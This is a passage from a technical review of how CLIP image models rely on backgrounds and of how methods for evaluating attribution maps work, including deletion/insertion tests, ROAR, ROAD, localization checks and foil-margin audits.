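These differences matter when comparing methods on the dataset. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, trains on the easy photographs and tests on the hard ones. A method that handled flying birds better would do well on this test even if it relied on backgrounds as much as before.

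A small editing experiment could distinguish between the explanations by cutting out foxes photographed on snow and on grass, then pasting each fox onto new pictures of both backgrounds. If accuracy depended on the new background, CLIP would be relying on the setting. If it depended instead on the background in the fox's original photograph, the coat or the pose would be responsible.

### Isolating the animal with a mask

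Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the gap remains without the background. Their method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation program to outline everything in the photograph. For each outlined region, it fills the rest of the picture with grey, crops to a square around the region and enlarges the crop. CLIP classifies each crop separately, and OCCAM uses the classification of one crop as its answer.

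Removing the background reduced the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The gap hardly changed for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, staying at about 10 and 6 points respectively. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should have brought the gap close to zero. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons too, and that backgrounds might not be the main one.

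The result for OpenAI's model is compatible with a large background effect, since 6.5 of the 15 points disappeared. But cropping also enlarges the animal, so if animals in the hard photographs tend to be smaller, some of the improvement comes from the extra detail. Cropping the photographs the same way without removing the background would show how much.

Errors in the masks may also account for part of the remaining 8.5 points, so better masks might reduce the gap further. The gap fell only to 12.7 points with outlines from FT-Dinosaur, a less accurate program. A vulture among branches is harder to outline than one in the sky, so poor masks probably hurt results more in the hard group.

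Another concern is how OCCAM selects the crop. The main version keeps the crop that gives the correct class the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. Rubinstein and colleagues use this version to find out what good selection could achieve, not as a practical method. This version gives CLIP several chances per photograph, and it could select a piece of scenery that resembles the correct class. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, it selected something other than the bird in five. The selection method seems to matter little on CounterAnimal, because a version that doesn't use the correct label left a gap of 8.8 points.

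Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a CLIP model that takes the mask as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. AlphaCLIP still receives the background, so this result doesn't show that most of the gap remains when the background is removed, although they present it as evidence of that. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP with the mask had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for ordinary CLIP with a grey background, and they attribute the difference to backgrounds that still affect AlphaCLIP. The grey-background results are therefore the ones to use for judging how much of the gap remains without the background.

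### Counting background-driven errors

Agarwal and colleagues examined each of CLIP ViT-B/16's errors. As on COVAR, they called an error background-driven if the CCI heatmap for the predicted class lay mainly on the background. They divided the foreground-driven errors by asking GPT-4o whether the correct and predicted classes look alike. If the answer was yes, they called the error fine-grained. The prompt contains only the two class names, so the answer is the same for every photograph of a chimpanzee that CLIP labels "siamang".

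CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues report background-driven error rates of 6.23 and 7.26 percent, which they call nearly identical. They conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

Like the rates for COVAR, these are almost certainly shares of the errors, not of all photographs. The paper gives a fine-grained rate of 60.4 percent for CounterAnimal, but CLIP misclassifies less than half of either group, so fine-grained errors can't make up 60.4 percent of all photographs. The table shows what each reading implies.

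| Share of all photographs | Easy | Hard | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 |
| Background-driven, if the rates are shares of errors | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 |
| Background-driven, if the rates are shares of photographs | 6.2% | 7.3% | 1.0 |

Errors labeled background-driven explain little of the gap, about a tenth on the first reading and about 7 percent on the second. But on the more likely reading, "nearly identical" is misleading, because a hard photograph is about 1.7 times as likely as an easy one to produce a background-driven error. The shares look similar because other errors are also more common on hard photographs.

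The size of the gap is uncertain. Without balancing the classes, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 of 73.9 percent on the easy photographs and 53.9 percent on the hard ones, a gap of 20.0 points. Agarwal and colleagues' error rates correspond to accuracies of 67.9 and 53.4 percent, a gap of 14.5 points. The two sets of results are close on the hard photographs but differ by six points on the easy ones, possibly because the studies used different prompts or photographs.

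### Close contests between look-alikes

As in COVAR, the background can cause an error even when the heatmap falls on the animal. Suppose a duck stands on a lawn, and CLIP's scores for "duck" and "goose" are each 0.22 plus the contributions of the animal and the background.

| Region | Contribution to "duck" | Contribution to "goose" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| Lawn | −0.002 | 0.003 |
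| Total score | 0.278 | 0.281 |

CLIP predicts "goose". If masking removes exactly these contributions, the CCI map for "goose" gives the bird 95 percent of the weight and the lawn 5 percent. The error would count as foreground-driven, and probably also as fine-grained, because ducks and geese look alike. Yet without the lawn, "duck" would score 0.280 and "goose" 0.278, so CLIP would correctly predict "duck".

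The map shows what makes the picture match "goose", which is mainly the bird. But the error depends on the difference between the "goose" and "duck" scores. The bird favours "duck" by 0.002 and the lawn favours "goose" by 0.005, so a map of the difference would highlight the lawn. Agarwal and colleagues could make such maps by measuring each cluster's effect on the correct class as well as the predicted one.

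Near misses are common in CounterAnimal. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups of 16.5 points when only the top answer counts, and 6.5 points when the correct class can be anywhere in the top five. In the hard group, the correct class ranked second to fifth in nearly three quarters of the errors. A small effect from the background could have changed the top answer in many of these cases, but so could an unusual pose or a brown coat.

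The objection may explain why the two reanalyses give such different impressions. Removing the background and cropping eliminated 43 percent of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, while background-driven errors account for about a tenth of the gap for ViT-B/16. A lawn that adds just enough evidence for the model to choose "goose" affects the first figure but isn't counted in the second. Running both analyses on the same model would be a better test, because these results come from different models and cropping enlarges the animals, which inflates the first figure by an unknown amount.

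### Searching for failures without choosing backgrounds

CounterAnimal can only reveal reliance on the 14 backgrounds that its makers labelled. In *From What to How*, Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues instead look inside CLIP for anything that contributes unusually strongly to a class. They train a sparse autoencoder on the final state of the class token, splitting it into 30,000 components, of which at most 64 are active for any picture. Many components respond to something recognizable. If $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$ and $s$ is the similarity score, its contribution is approximately

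$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimates how much the score would fall if one set the component to zero. For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of this contribution over training pictures of the class. They then take pictures of other things that also score highly for the class, and calculate

$$z = \frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

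The search flags a component when $z$ is above 3, and a person then inspects what the component responds to. Suppose a water component contributes 0.010 to "duck" on average in duck photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If it contributes 0.025 in a photograph of an empty pond, $z$ is 3.75, and the search flags it.

The more than 220 failures the search found include some with compound names such as "Egyptian cat". Only the failures caused by misleading surroundings match what CounterAnimal is meant to capture. With compound names and ambiguous words, CLIP may be using the region that matches its interpretation of the text, so removing the background wouldn't help.

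However, searching for unusual contributions can miss the scenery on which CLIP relies most consistently. If the water component also contributed about 0.025 in ordinary duck photographs, its contribution in the empty pond would be normal and $z$ would be near zero. The method also shows what CLIP responded to but not where in the image, because the components come from the class token.

### Text prompts and trained classifiers

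Dreyer and colleagues used the flagged pictures and 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet to compare two ways of classifying with CLIP's image vectors. One scores an image's vector against the text for a class, and the other trains a linear classifier on labeled image vectors. They measured how often a true picture of a class scores higher than a misleading one.

Scoring against text was more robust to spurious surroundings, while the linear classifiers did better on ambiguous names and on pictures containing writing. Their advantage on ambiguous names makes sense, because a classifier trained on labelled pictures of cranes doesn't depend on the meaning of the word "crane". Larger CLIP models generally did better. Fuller prompts also helped, especially when the picture contained writing.

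The advantage over linear classifiers seems to conflict with CounterAnimal, on which ImageNet-trained models did better than CLIP, but the source of the test pictures matters here too. Features known from ImageNet are likely to mislead a classifier trained on ImageNet, just as backgrounds selected with CLIP are likely to mislead CLIP. This test also includes the flagged pictures, which come from CLIP's failures, so it is more mixed than CounterAnimal, and its result may depend on the balance between the two sources.

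A trained medical classifier can rely strongly on an incidental cue. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the image vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for pictures of skin lesions. Two of its most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the pictures made the classifier more likely to label lesions as harmless, lowering accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 percent and raising it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. Redness is incidental in the background but core in the lesion itself, where it can be a sign of melanoma.

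## Testing attributions by deleting and inserting pixels

Counting background-driven errors with CCI only works if its heatmaps show which parts of the image CLIP used. Researchers usually check a heatmap by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and recording how quickly the prediction fails. If CLIP recognized a duck by its head and the heatmap ranks the head highest, the model should stop predicting "duck" after a few removals. The test grew out of pixel-flipping, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes as removing features from most to least relevant while monitoring the network's output.

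### Two curves and their areas

The deletion test starts with the complete picture and removes pixels in the map's order. The insertion test starts with an empty picture and restores pixels in the same order. Plotting accuracy after each step gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. Zhao and colleagues calculate the area as the average accuracy over $N$ steps:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Acc_{del}^{(n)}, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Acc_{ins}^{(n)}$$

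A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose that over four deletion steps, CLIP's accuracy on some duck photographs falls to 60, 30, 20 and 10 percent with one map and to 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent with another. The deletion scores are 0.30 and 0.65, so the first map better identified the pixels CLIP needed.

For CLIP, the test runs for 100 steps, each changing about 0.5 percent of the pixels, and ends when it has altered half the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a step covers about 250 pixels, nearly the area of one 16 × 16 patch. Agarwal and colleagues replace deleted pixels with random noise and insert pixels onto a blank canvas. CCI gives one value per patch, so they first enlarge its 14 × 14 map to the size of the picture. After every step, CLIP classifies the altered picture among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

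On COCO, the altered picture replaces the original in a collection, and the test measures whether CLIP can still match it with its caption. In the image retrieval version, CLIP searches the collection with the caption, and top-5 accuracy is the share of searches that return the altered picture among the first five results.

| Method | ImageNet deletion, top-1 (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion, top-1 (higher is better) | COCO image retrieval deletion, top-5 (lower is better) | COCO image retrieval insertion, top-5 (higher is better) |
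|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.3831 | 0.2492 | 0.3554 | 0.2552 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.3417 | 0.2682 | 0.3502 | 0.2216 |
| M2IB | 0.3630 | 0.3351 | 0.3671 | 0.3004 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.2848 | 0.3335 | 0.2841 | 0.2953 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.3115 | 0.3832 | 0.3652 | 0.2941 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 | 0.2670 | 0.3203 |
| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 | 0.1056 | 0.3513 |

CCI has the best score in every column, but its lead is much larger in the deletion tests. Compared with Grad-ECLIP, it lowers the deletion score by 27 percent on ImageNet and 60 percent on COCO, but raises the insertion score by only 9 and 10 percent. Some of the deletion result may therefore come from how CLIP reacts to large areas of noise. The scores for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to three decimals, so Agarwal and colleagues may have taken them from their paper. In that case, the comparison is fair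 only if both groups filled the deleted pixels the same way.

CLIP Surgery does about as well as Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet insertion but much worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that its maps have nearly the same high value all over the object, so the first steps don't remove the most important pixels. This explanation can't hold for every method, because CCI gives every patch in a cluster the same weight and still has the best deletion scores.

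Zhao and colleagues also subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get an overall measure. On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.137 and Grad-CAM scores −0.074. Because the test stops halfway, the deletion pictures always show at least half of the original and the insertion pictures at most half. Even a random map would therefore have a clearly negative score, so a negative score doesn't mean that a map is worse than random. Neither paper's table of results includes a random map for comparison.

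### How much to delete

Baniecki and colleagues plot the curves from nothing hidden to everything hidden, and delete words as well as patches. They measure the similarity score instead of accuracy, rescaled so that the complete image-text pair scores 100 percent and the fully masked pair scores 0. Over this full range, a random order gives an area of zero between the two curves.

FIxLIP also predicts how combinations of patches and words affect the score, so the test need not follow a single ranking. For each number of visible patches and words, the insertion curve uses the combination with the highest predicted score, and the deletion curve uses the one with the lowest. The best pair of patches might show the duck's head and body even if the best single patch shows water. On 1,000 COCO image-text pairs, FIxLIP had a larger area between the curves than Grad-ECLIP and XCLIP. It also found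 patches and words whose removal raised the score.

The version of FIxLIP fitted to lightly masked inputs ($p=0.7$) is more faithful when up to half of the input is missing, and the version fitted to heavily masked inputs ($p=0.3$) is more faithful when more is missing. If a test stopped halfway, the $p=0.7$ version would probably score better on deletion and the $p=0.3$ version on insertion.

The ranking of different methods can change in the same way. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a network to produce masks for a ResNet-18 classifier and compared them with occlusion, which slides a blank square across the picture. On 500 ImageNet pictures, occlusion did better until about 20 percent of the pixels had changed, then the learned masks did better. On insertion, occlusion moved ahead again at about 60 percent.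 The final insertion scores were almost equal, at 57.5 percent for the masks and 57.2 percent for occlusion, so they don't show that the lead changed twice. If researchers only need to find the few most important regions, the start of the curve matters more than the total area.

### Other reasons for a curve to fall

The test relies on the assumption that accuracy falls because CLIP has lost information it was using, but the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found can also lower accuracy, because CLIP wasn't trained on photographs that are half noise. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) illustrates this by including a random pixel order in a comparison of attribution methods. Deleting isolated pixels lowers the prediction even when the order carries no information about the model, so part of every method's score comes from damage to the picture.

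The size of this effect depends on the fill and the network. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces deleted regions with content generated by a diffusion model. For a binary classifier and for VGG, a convolutional network, attribution methods outperformed random pixels by a wider margin with this fill than with the usual ones. For a vision transformer, the results were about the same as with blurring or an average colour. CLIP's transformer versions may therefore be less affected by unnatural fills than older networks, but someone would need to repeat the comparison on CLIP to confirm this.

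Deletion and insertion tests also favor methods that mask regions, because the tests mask regions too. CCI ranks clusters by how much the score drops without them, which is very similar to what the deletion test measures, although CCI blocks attention to one cluster at a time while the test adds noise to more and more pixels. The search methods of Gu and colleagues overlap with the insertion test more closely, because they maximize the same sufficiency score that the insertion curve measures. Their high insertion scores show that the search works, but are weak evidence that its maps would predict the effect of other changes, such as a new background.

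Methods that trace contributions have the opposite problem. In the earlier example, the water supplied 40 percent of the duck score, but hiding it changed nothing. A map that correctly showed the water's contribution could still do badly in the deletion test.

### The shape of the deleted area

A map's score can also depend on whether it marks solid areas or scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted pixels at random from the bird photographs in CUB, either separately or as a single rectangle, and retrained the classifier on the damaged pictures. When half of each picture was gone, accuracy was 71 percent with separate pixels deleted and 28 percent with a rectangle deleted. Neither pattern contained any information about the model, but the rectangle would have scored far better as an attribution map.

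Blurring a map turns scattered pixels into more solid areas but can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The results for Grad-CAM maps, however, were inconclusive, probably because those maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect on a smaller scale, when smoothing its own maps brought their results level with Grad-CAM's.

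The effect can reverse without retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that scattered grey patches confused a ResNet-50 more than a solid grey area did. The shape of CCI's large clusters could therefore help or hurt its scores in the CLIP tests. Averaging Grad-ECLIP's values within CCI's clusters would give both methods' maps the same shapes. If Grad-ECLIP's ImageNet deletion score then fell from 0.25 to nearly 0.18, shape would explain most of CCI's lead. Deleting the clusters in a random order would be a suitable baseline.

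### Retraining and other remedies

The retraining that Song and colleagues used comes from ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new model on the damaged pictures, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on pictures with the same fill in place of the deleted pixels, a drop in accuracy is more likely to come from the missing information than from the fill.

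The main drawback is the amount of training required. The original benchmark involved training five models for each method and each amount of deletion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three runs each, or 120 trainings, and had to use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, because ImageNet would have required too much computation. Most researchers could not train CLIP that many times on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

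Another problem with ROAR, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, is that it measures a series of new models, so its results depend more on which features are useful in the dataset than on the original model. Suppose CLIP recognizes ducks by the water and a map correctly highlights the water. ROAR deletes the water from every picture and trains a new model, which learns to recognize the bird. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. For a study of spurious reliance, this problem is more serious than the computation needed for retraining.

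ROAD (Remove and Debias), from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), avoids retraining by using a less conspicuous fill. It replaces each deleted pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. With this fill, the rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and 0.94 when the least relevant were deleted first.

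ROAD needs little enough computation to use with CLIP, but it can only fill a hole by continuing the colours around it. If the test deletes a duck from the middle of a pond, the filled area may look like water, but if it deletes the pond, which reaches the edges of the picture, the fill has little to draw on except the duck. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also still favours blurry maps, since Gaussian blurring improved the scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

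*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs, so that masked pictures resemble its training data. Because the masks don't depend on any attribution method, one fine-tuned model can be used to test all of them. This takes far less compute than ROAR, but the test still runs on an altered copy of the model. A CLIP model fine-tuned on pictures with random gaps might learn to rely on the duck when the water is missing, even if the original model didn't. *F-Fidelity* leaves fine-tuning with limited data to future work, and few researchers have access to the data that CLIP models were trained on.

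In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) try to separate the effect of the fill from the ranking of methods without changing the model. Different fills produce contradictory rankings, and so does the choice between deleting the most and the least influential pixels first. They combine the two orders in one measure by subtracting one curve from the other. If the fill lowers the score by 0.05 at the same step in both orders, the subtraction cancels that drop, but it doesn't cancel damage that depends on the shape of the deleted area.

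This remedy would require almost no extra computation for CLIP. Inserting the most important pixels first produces the same pictures as deleting the least important first, in reverse order, if both use the same fill. The current protocol uses noise for one curve and a blank canvas for the other, and it covers only half of each. Using one fill and steps of 1 percent would give both curves in full from the same number of pictures.

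### Breast scans under four fills

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much these choices can matter for a transformer. They trained a model to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model combines a DINOv3 image encoder, which isn't CLIP-style, with a second transformer that joins the slices of a scan. They deleted patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5 percent and measured the average confidence. The table shows some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

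| Order of deletion | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black fill, none of the methods is clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than one. With blocked attention, HiResCAM outperforms the random order by 0.095 and Grad-CAM outperforms it by 0.176. A researcher who used only black fill could have concluded that all the maps were useless.

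The two best methods also swap ranks depending on how pixels are deleted, but this evidence is weaker because their confidence intervals overlap. Grad-CAM is ahead with white fill, and Gradient Attention Rollout is barely ahead with black fill. When attention is blocked instead, they tie over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout leads over the first 30 percent (0.110 compared with 0.117).

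Poolpol and colleagues consider blocked attention the most principled option, and it separates the methods from the random order most clearly. But some of that separation could come from the shape of the deleted regions, because a random order deletes scattered patches and the maps may mark more solid areas. A random block of patches would have been a harder baseline to beat.

The study also compares class-specific maps with maps averaged over all three classes. With blocked attention, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. Part of a method's advantage can therefore come from producing a map specific to the class being explained. This also applies to the CLIP results, where Grad-ECLIP produces a different map for each text and raw attention produces the same map for all of them.

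The scans, the small test set and the model's 57 percent accuracy limit how far the figures apply to CLIP, but the risk of choosing convenient settings is more general. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings of such tests can substantially alter the results, and proposes ranking attribution methods across many settings. For CLIP, that would mean comparing CCI and Grad-ECLIP again with several fills, including blocked attention.

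### A good score for a map of the water

Even in a well-designed test, an average score can hide failures on the pictures that matter most for spurious reliance. Suppose CLIP relies on the object in 90 percent of pictures and on the scenery in the rest. A method that always highlights the object might have a deletion score of 0.15 on the first group and 0.45 on the second, for an average of 0.18. A method that always highlights the right region might score 0.15 on both. Their averages differ by only 0.03, less than half the gap between CCI and Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet, although the first method misses every case of spurious reliance. Reporting separate scores for pictures whose prediction changes with the background would reveal those failures.

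For a single picture, a good score is evidence that the highlighted region matters to the model. If CLIP labels a picture "duck" because of the water, a map that ranks the water first will make accuracy fall quickly on deletion and rise quickly on insertion. A map that ranks the bird first would score equally well for a model that relies on the bird. The score depends only on the order of the pixels and the model's outputs, so it does not distinguish between pixels that show a duck and pixels that show a pond.

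## Testing attributions against known objects, rival classes and human judgement

Localization tests do make that distinction, because they compare the map with an outline or box that marks the duck. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. Other tests measure the share of the map's heat that falls on the object, or the IoU between the map's bright area and the object's outline. Zhao and colleagues used all three to compare maps for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S.

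| Method | Pointing game hits | Share of heat on the object | IoU with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 12.2% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 18.5% | 31.5% | 12.5% |
| M2IB | 26.4% | 35.6% | 14.7% |
| MaskCLIP | 40.4% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| CLIP Surgery | 57.6% | 39.8% | 34.7% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0% | 60.0% | 28.7% |

Grad-ECLIP scores far higher in the pointing game, but CLIP Surgery has the higher IoU because it gives high values to nearly the whole object. Covering the whole object raises IoU even if CLIP recognizes a duck mainly by its head. When Zhao and colleagues removed Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights, its IoU rose to 33.1 percent, but its deletion and insertion scores got worse.

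As with the scores in the CLIP Surgery paper, a faithful map does worse on these tests whenever CLIP uses the background. If CLIP relies on the duck in 80 of 100 pictures and on the water in the other 20, a faithful map hits the duck in only 80, while a program that outlines ducks without running CLIP hits it in all 100. Zhao and colleagues themselves caution that localization does not measure faithfulness.

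A low score is therefore hard to interpret. On chest X-rays with boxes around the abnormal areas, M2IB had the highest IoU of six methods, at only 22.6 percent. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* points out that the model, a CLIP fine-tuned on X-rays, may have learned only a rough link between images and reports. If so, even a map that showed exactly what the model used would score badly. The boxes also lower the score, since a perfect outline of something that fills half its box has an IoU of 50 percent. The test would be fairer on images where CLIP's prediction stays the same across several backgrounds, because CLIP is more likely to have used the object in those images.

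### Randomizing the model

The duck-outlining program fails a different test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, either across the whole model in stages or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A map that barely changes can't depend much on what the model learned, even if it outlines the duck neatly.

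M2IB passes this check on CLIP, judging by example maps that change as more layers are randomized. Passing is weak evidence, though, because a map of pure noise would change too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that random factors in an explanation can raise its score in the check. It also argues that a clean map may reasonably keep some of its shape when only the top layers are randomized, because some properties of the network's activations hardly change. In CLIP, for example, randomizing the last block doesn't affect the patch tokens that enter it, which may still separate the duck from the water.

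### Four photographs in one picture

Baniecki and colleagues designed a pointing game for explanations that link words to regions. They combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture, such as a cat, a goldfish, a plane and a pizza, and paired it with a text naming one to four of them. They used ten sets of four classes with 50 pictures each. The word "cat" should have positive interactions with the cat's part of the picture, and any interactions with the other parts should be negative. If $e_{in,k}$ stands for the interactions between word $k$ and its own patches, and $e_{out,k}$ for those between the word and all other patches, the score is

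$$PGR = \frac{\sum_k\left(\|e_{in,k}^{+}\|_1+\|e_{out,k}^{-}\|_1\right)}{\sum_k\left(\|e_{in,k}\|_1+\|e_{out,k}\|_1\right)}$$

The bars add up absolute values, and the plus and minus signs select the positive and negative interactions. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
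| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP ($p=0.7$) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that methods without interactions, such as Grad-ECLIP, fail a basic sanity check, but the check scores interaction terms, which these methods don't produce. Setting the missing terms to zero, as the paper describes, would make the formula zero divided by zero. The published scores look instead as if all the words shared one heat map. Heat on the cat would then count as correct for "cat" and wrong for "goldfish", "plane" and "pizza". With $n$ objects named, an ideal map without negative values would score about $1/n$, or 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 for one to four objects.

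Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits for two or more objects, so its fall from 0.68 to 0.28 is mostly due to the scoring rule. A fairer comparison would run Grad-ECLIP separately for each word, which takes a fraction of a second. The random baseline of 0.25 is also too low for the interaction methods. That baseline suits a flat map without negative values, but interactions with random signs would score about 0.5. FIxLIP and XCLIP still score well above that.

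The test seems to count everything in a photograph's part of the picture as the object. If so, it can't detect reliance on scenery, because highlighting the water around a goldfish counts as much as highlighting the goldfish. The test can also give a low mark to a faithful explanation, for example if the fur of a husky in the picture really raises the score for "cat".

XCLIP did best when the text named several objects, but it did worse than FIxLIP in the deletion and insertion tests. Baniecki and colleagues suggest this is because XCLIP leaves out the effects of single patches and words, and of pairs within the image or within the text. The test with several named objects doesn't require any of these effects.

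Results can also change with the model. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) repeated the test with a partly different set of ten classes and added newer models. It left out MaskCLIP for the largest model, a two-billion-parameter MetaCLIP-2 encoder, because MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable. MaskCLIP assumes that a patch's value vector in the last layer describes that patch, and its original experiments used a much smaller CLIP model.

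### A region that supports "bird" but not "duck"

A region can lie entirely on the duck and still not help CLIP tell a duck from a goose. Suppose masking the body or the bill lowers the scaled similarity scores by these amounts:

| Masked region | Drop for "duck" | Drop for "goose" | Drop for "swan" | Drop for "car" | Average drop for the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
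| Bill | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Masking the body lowers the goose score more than the duck score, which makes the odds of "duck" against "goose" about 1.65 times as high ($e^{0.5}$). The body supports "bird" in general, though it can look like good evidence for "duck" because masking it lowers the duck score by more than the average for the other classes. The bill contributes less to the duck score than the body does, but it favours "duck" over every other class.

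Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Foils*, tested how often this happens with CCI. For each picture they took the region whose masking most lowers the score of the target class $t$. If $d_c$ is the drop in the score for class $c$, the region's margin is

$$P = d_t - \max_{f\neq t} d_f$$

The worst foil is the non-target class with the largest drop. A region fails if its margin $P$ is negative. In the example, the margin is $3.0-3.5=-0.5$ for the body and $1.0-0.3=0.7$ for the bill. Liu and colleagues chose regions using the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then averaged the drops over three other prompts to avoid judging a region by the prompt that selected it. They blocked attention in every layer.

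The audit covered 27,708 COCO pictures and 1,943 Pascal VOC pictures, each tested with two CLIP models, for 59,302 image-model records in total. The target was the largest object in the picture. It had to cover between 2 and 80 percent of the picture, which also had to contain at least one other kind of object. The foils were the other 79 COCO classes or the other 19 VOC classes.

Liu and colleagues then kept only regions that passed two checks. At least half of a region's patches had to be centred inside the target's boxes, and the target's drop had to exceed the foils' average drop. Nearly two thirds of the records passed.

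| Pictures and model | Regions that passed both checks | Failed against the worst foil | Failed with annotated competitors excluded | Failed with as many random classes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 17,726 | 64.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | 17,848 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| VOC, ViT-B/16 | 1,209 | 42.3% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| VOC, ViT-B/32 | 1,227 | 41.1% | 39.7% | 40.2% |

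Excluding every class that annotators had marked in the picture lowered the failure rate by less than 1.5 points, and on VOC it wasn't clearly better than excluding random classes. This tested whether failures could be harmless because the foil is also in the picture. A region on a horse might include part of its rider, for instance, so masking it would lower the score for "person".

Many of the failures are also large. On COCO, 35 to 36 percent of the regions had a margin below −0.5, compared with 12 to 14 percent on VOC. The margin for the duck's body is just above −0.5.

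However, the test is strict, because the target's drop must be the largest of 80. If the drops were unrelated to the class, this would happen only about once in 80 times, whereas the COCO regions passed about 35 percent of the time. The failure rate on VOC may be lower partly because VOC has fewer foils. The foil with the largest drop also need not be a serious rival. When a furry region is removed, the score for "sheep" might fall more than the score for "dog", even if CLIP would never have predicted "sheep".

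A failing region can still be the one that matters most to the target's score, which is all that CCI is meant to identify. In the audit, this was often not the region that distinguishes the target from rival classes. COCO and VOC each have only one class for birds, so none of these failures can come from confusion between species. Failures might be even more common with ImageNet's many bird species as foils.

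### Why another region seldom repairs a failure

CCI had divided each picture into eight regions, so Liu and colleagues checked whether any of the others would pass. None did for 92 to 94 percent of the COCO failures and 69 to 73 percent of the VOC failures. The clusters group patches that the model represents similarly, so there is no reason to expect one of them to contain only the features that separate the target from its rivals.

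Where a passing region existed, it usually mattered much less to the target than the original region did. Liu and colleagues required a replacement to lower the target's scaled score nearly as much as the original, falling short by at most 0.02. The bill in the example misses this limit by 1.98. Under this limit, only 0.16 to 0.98 percent of the failures could be repaired.

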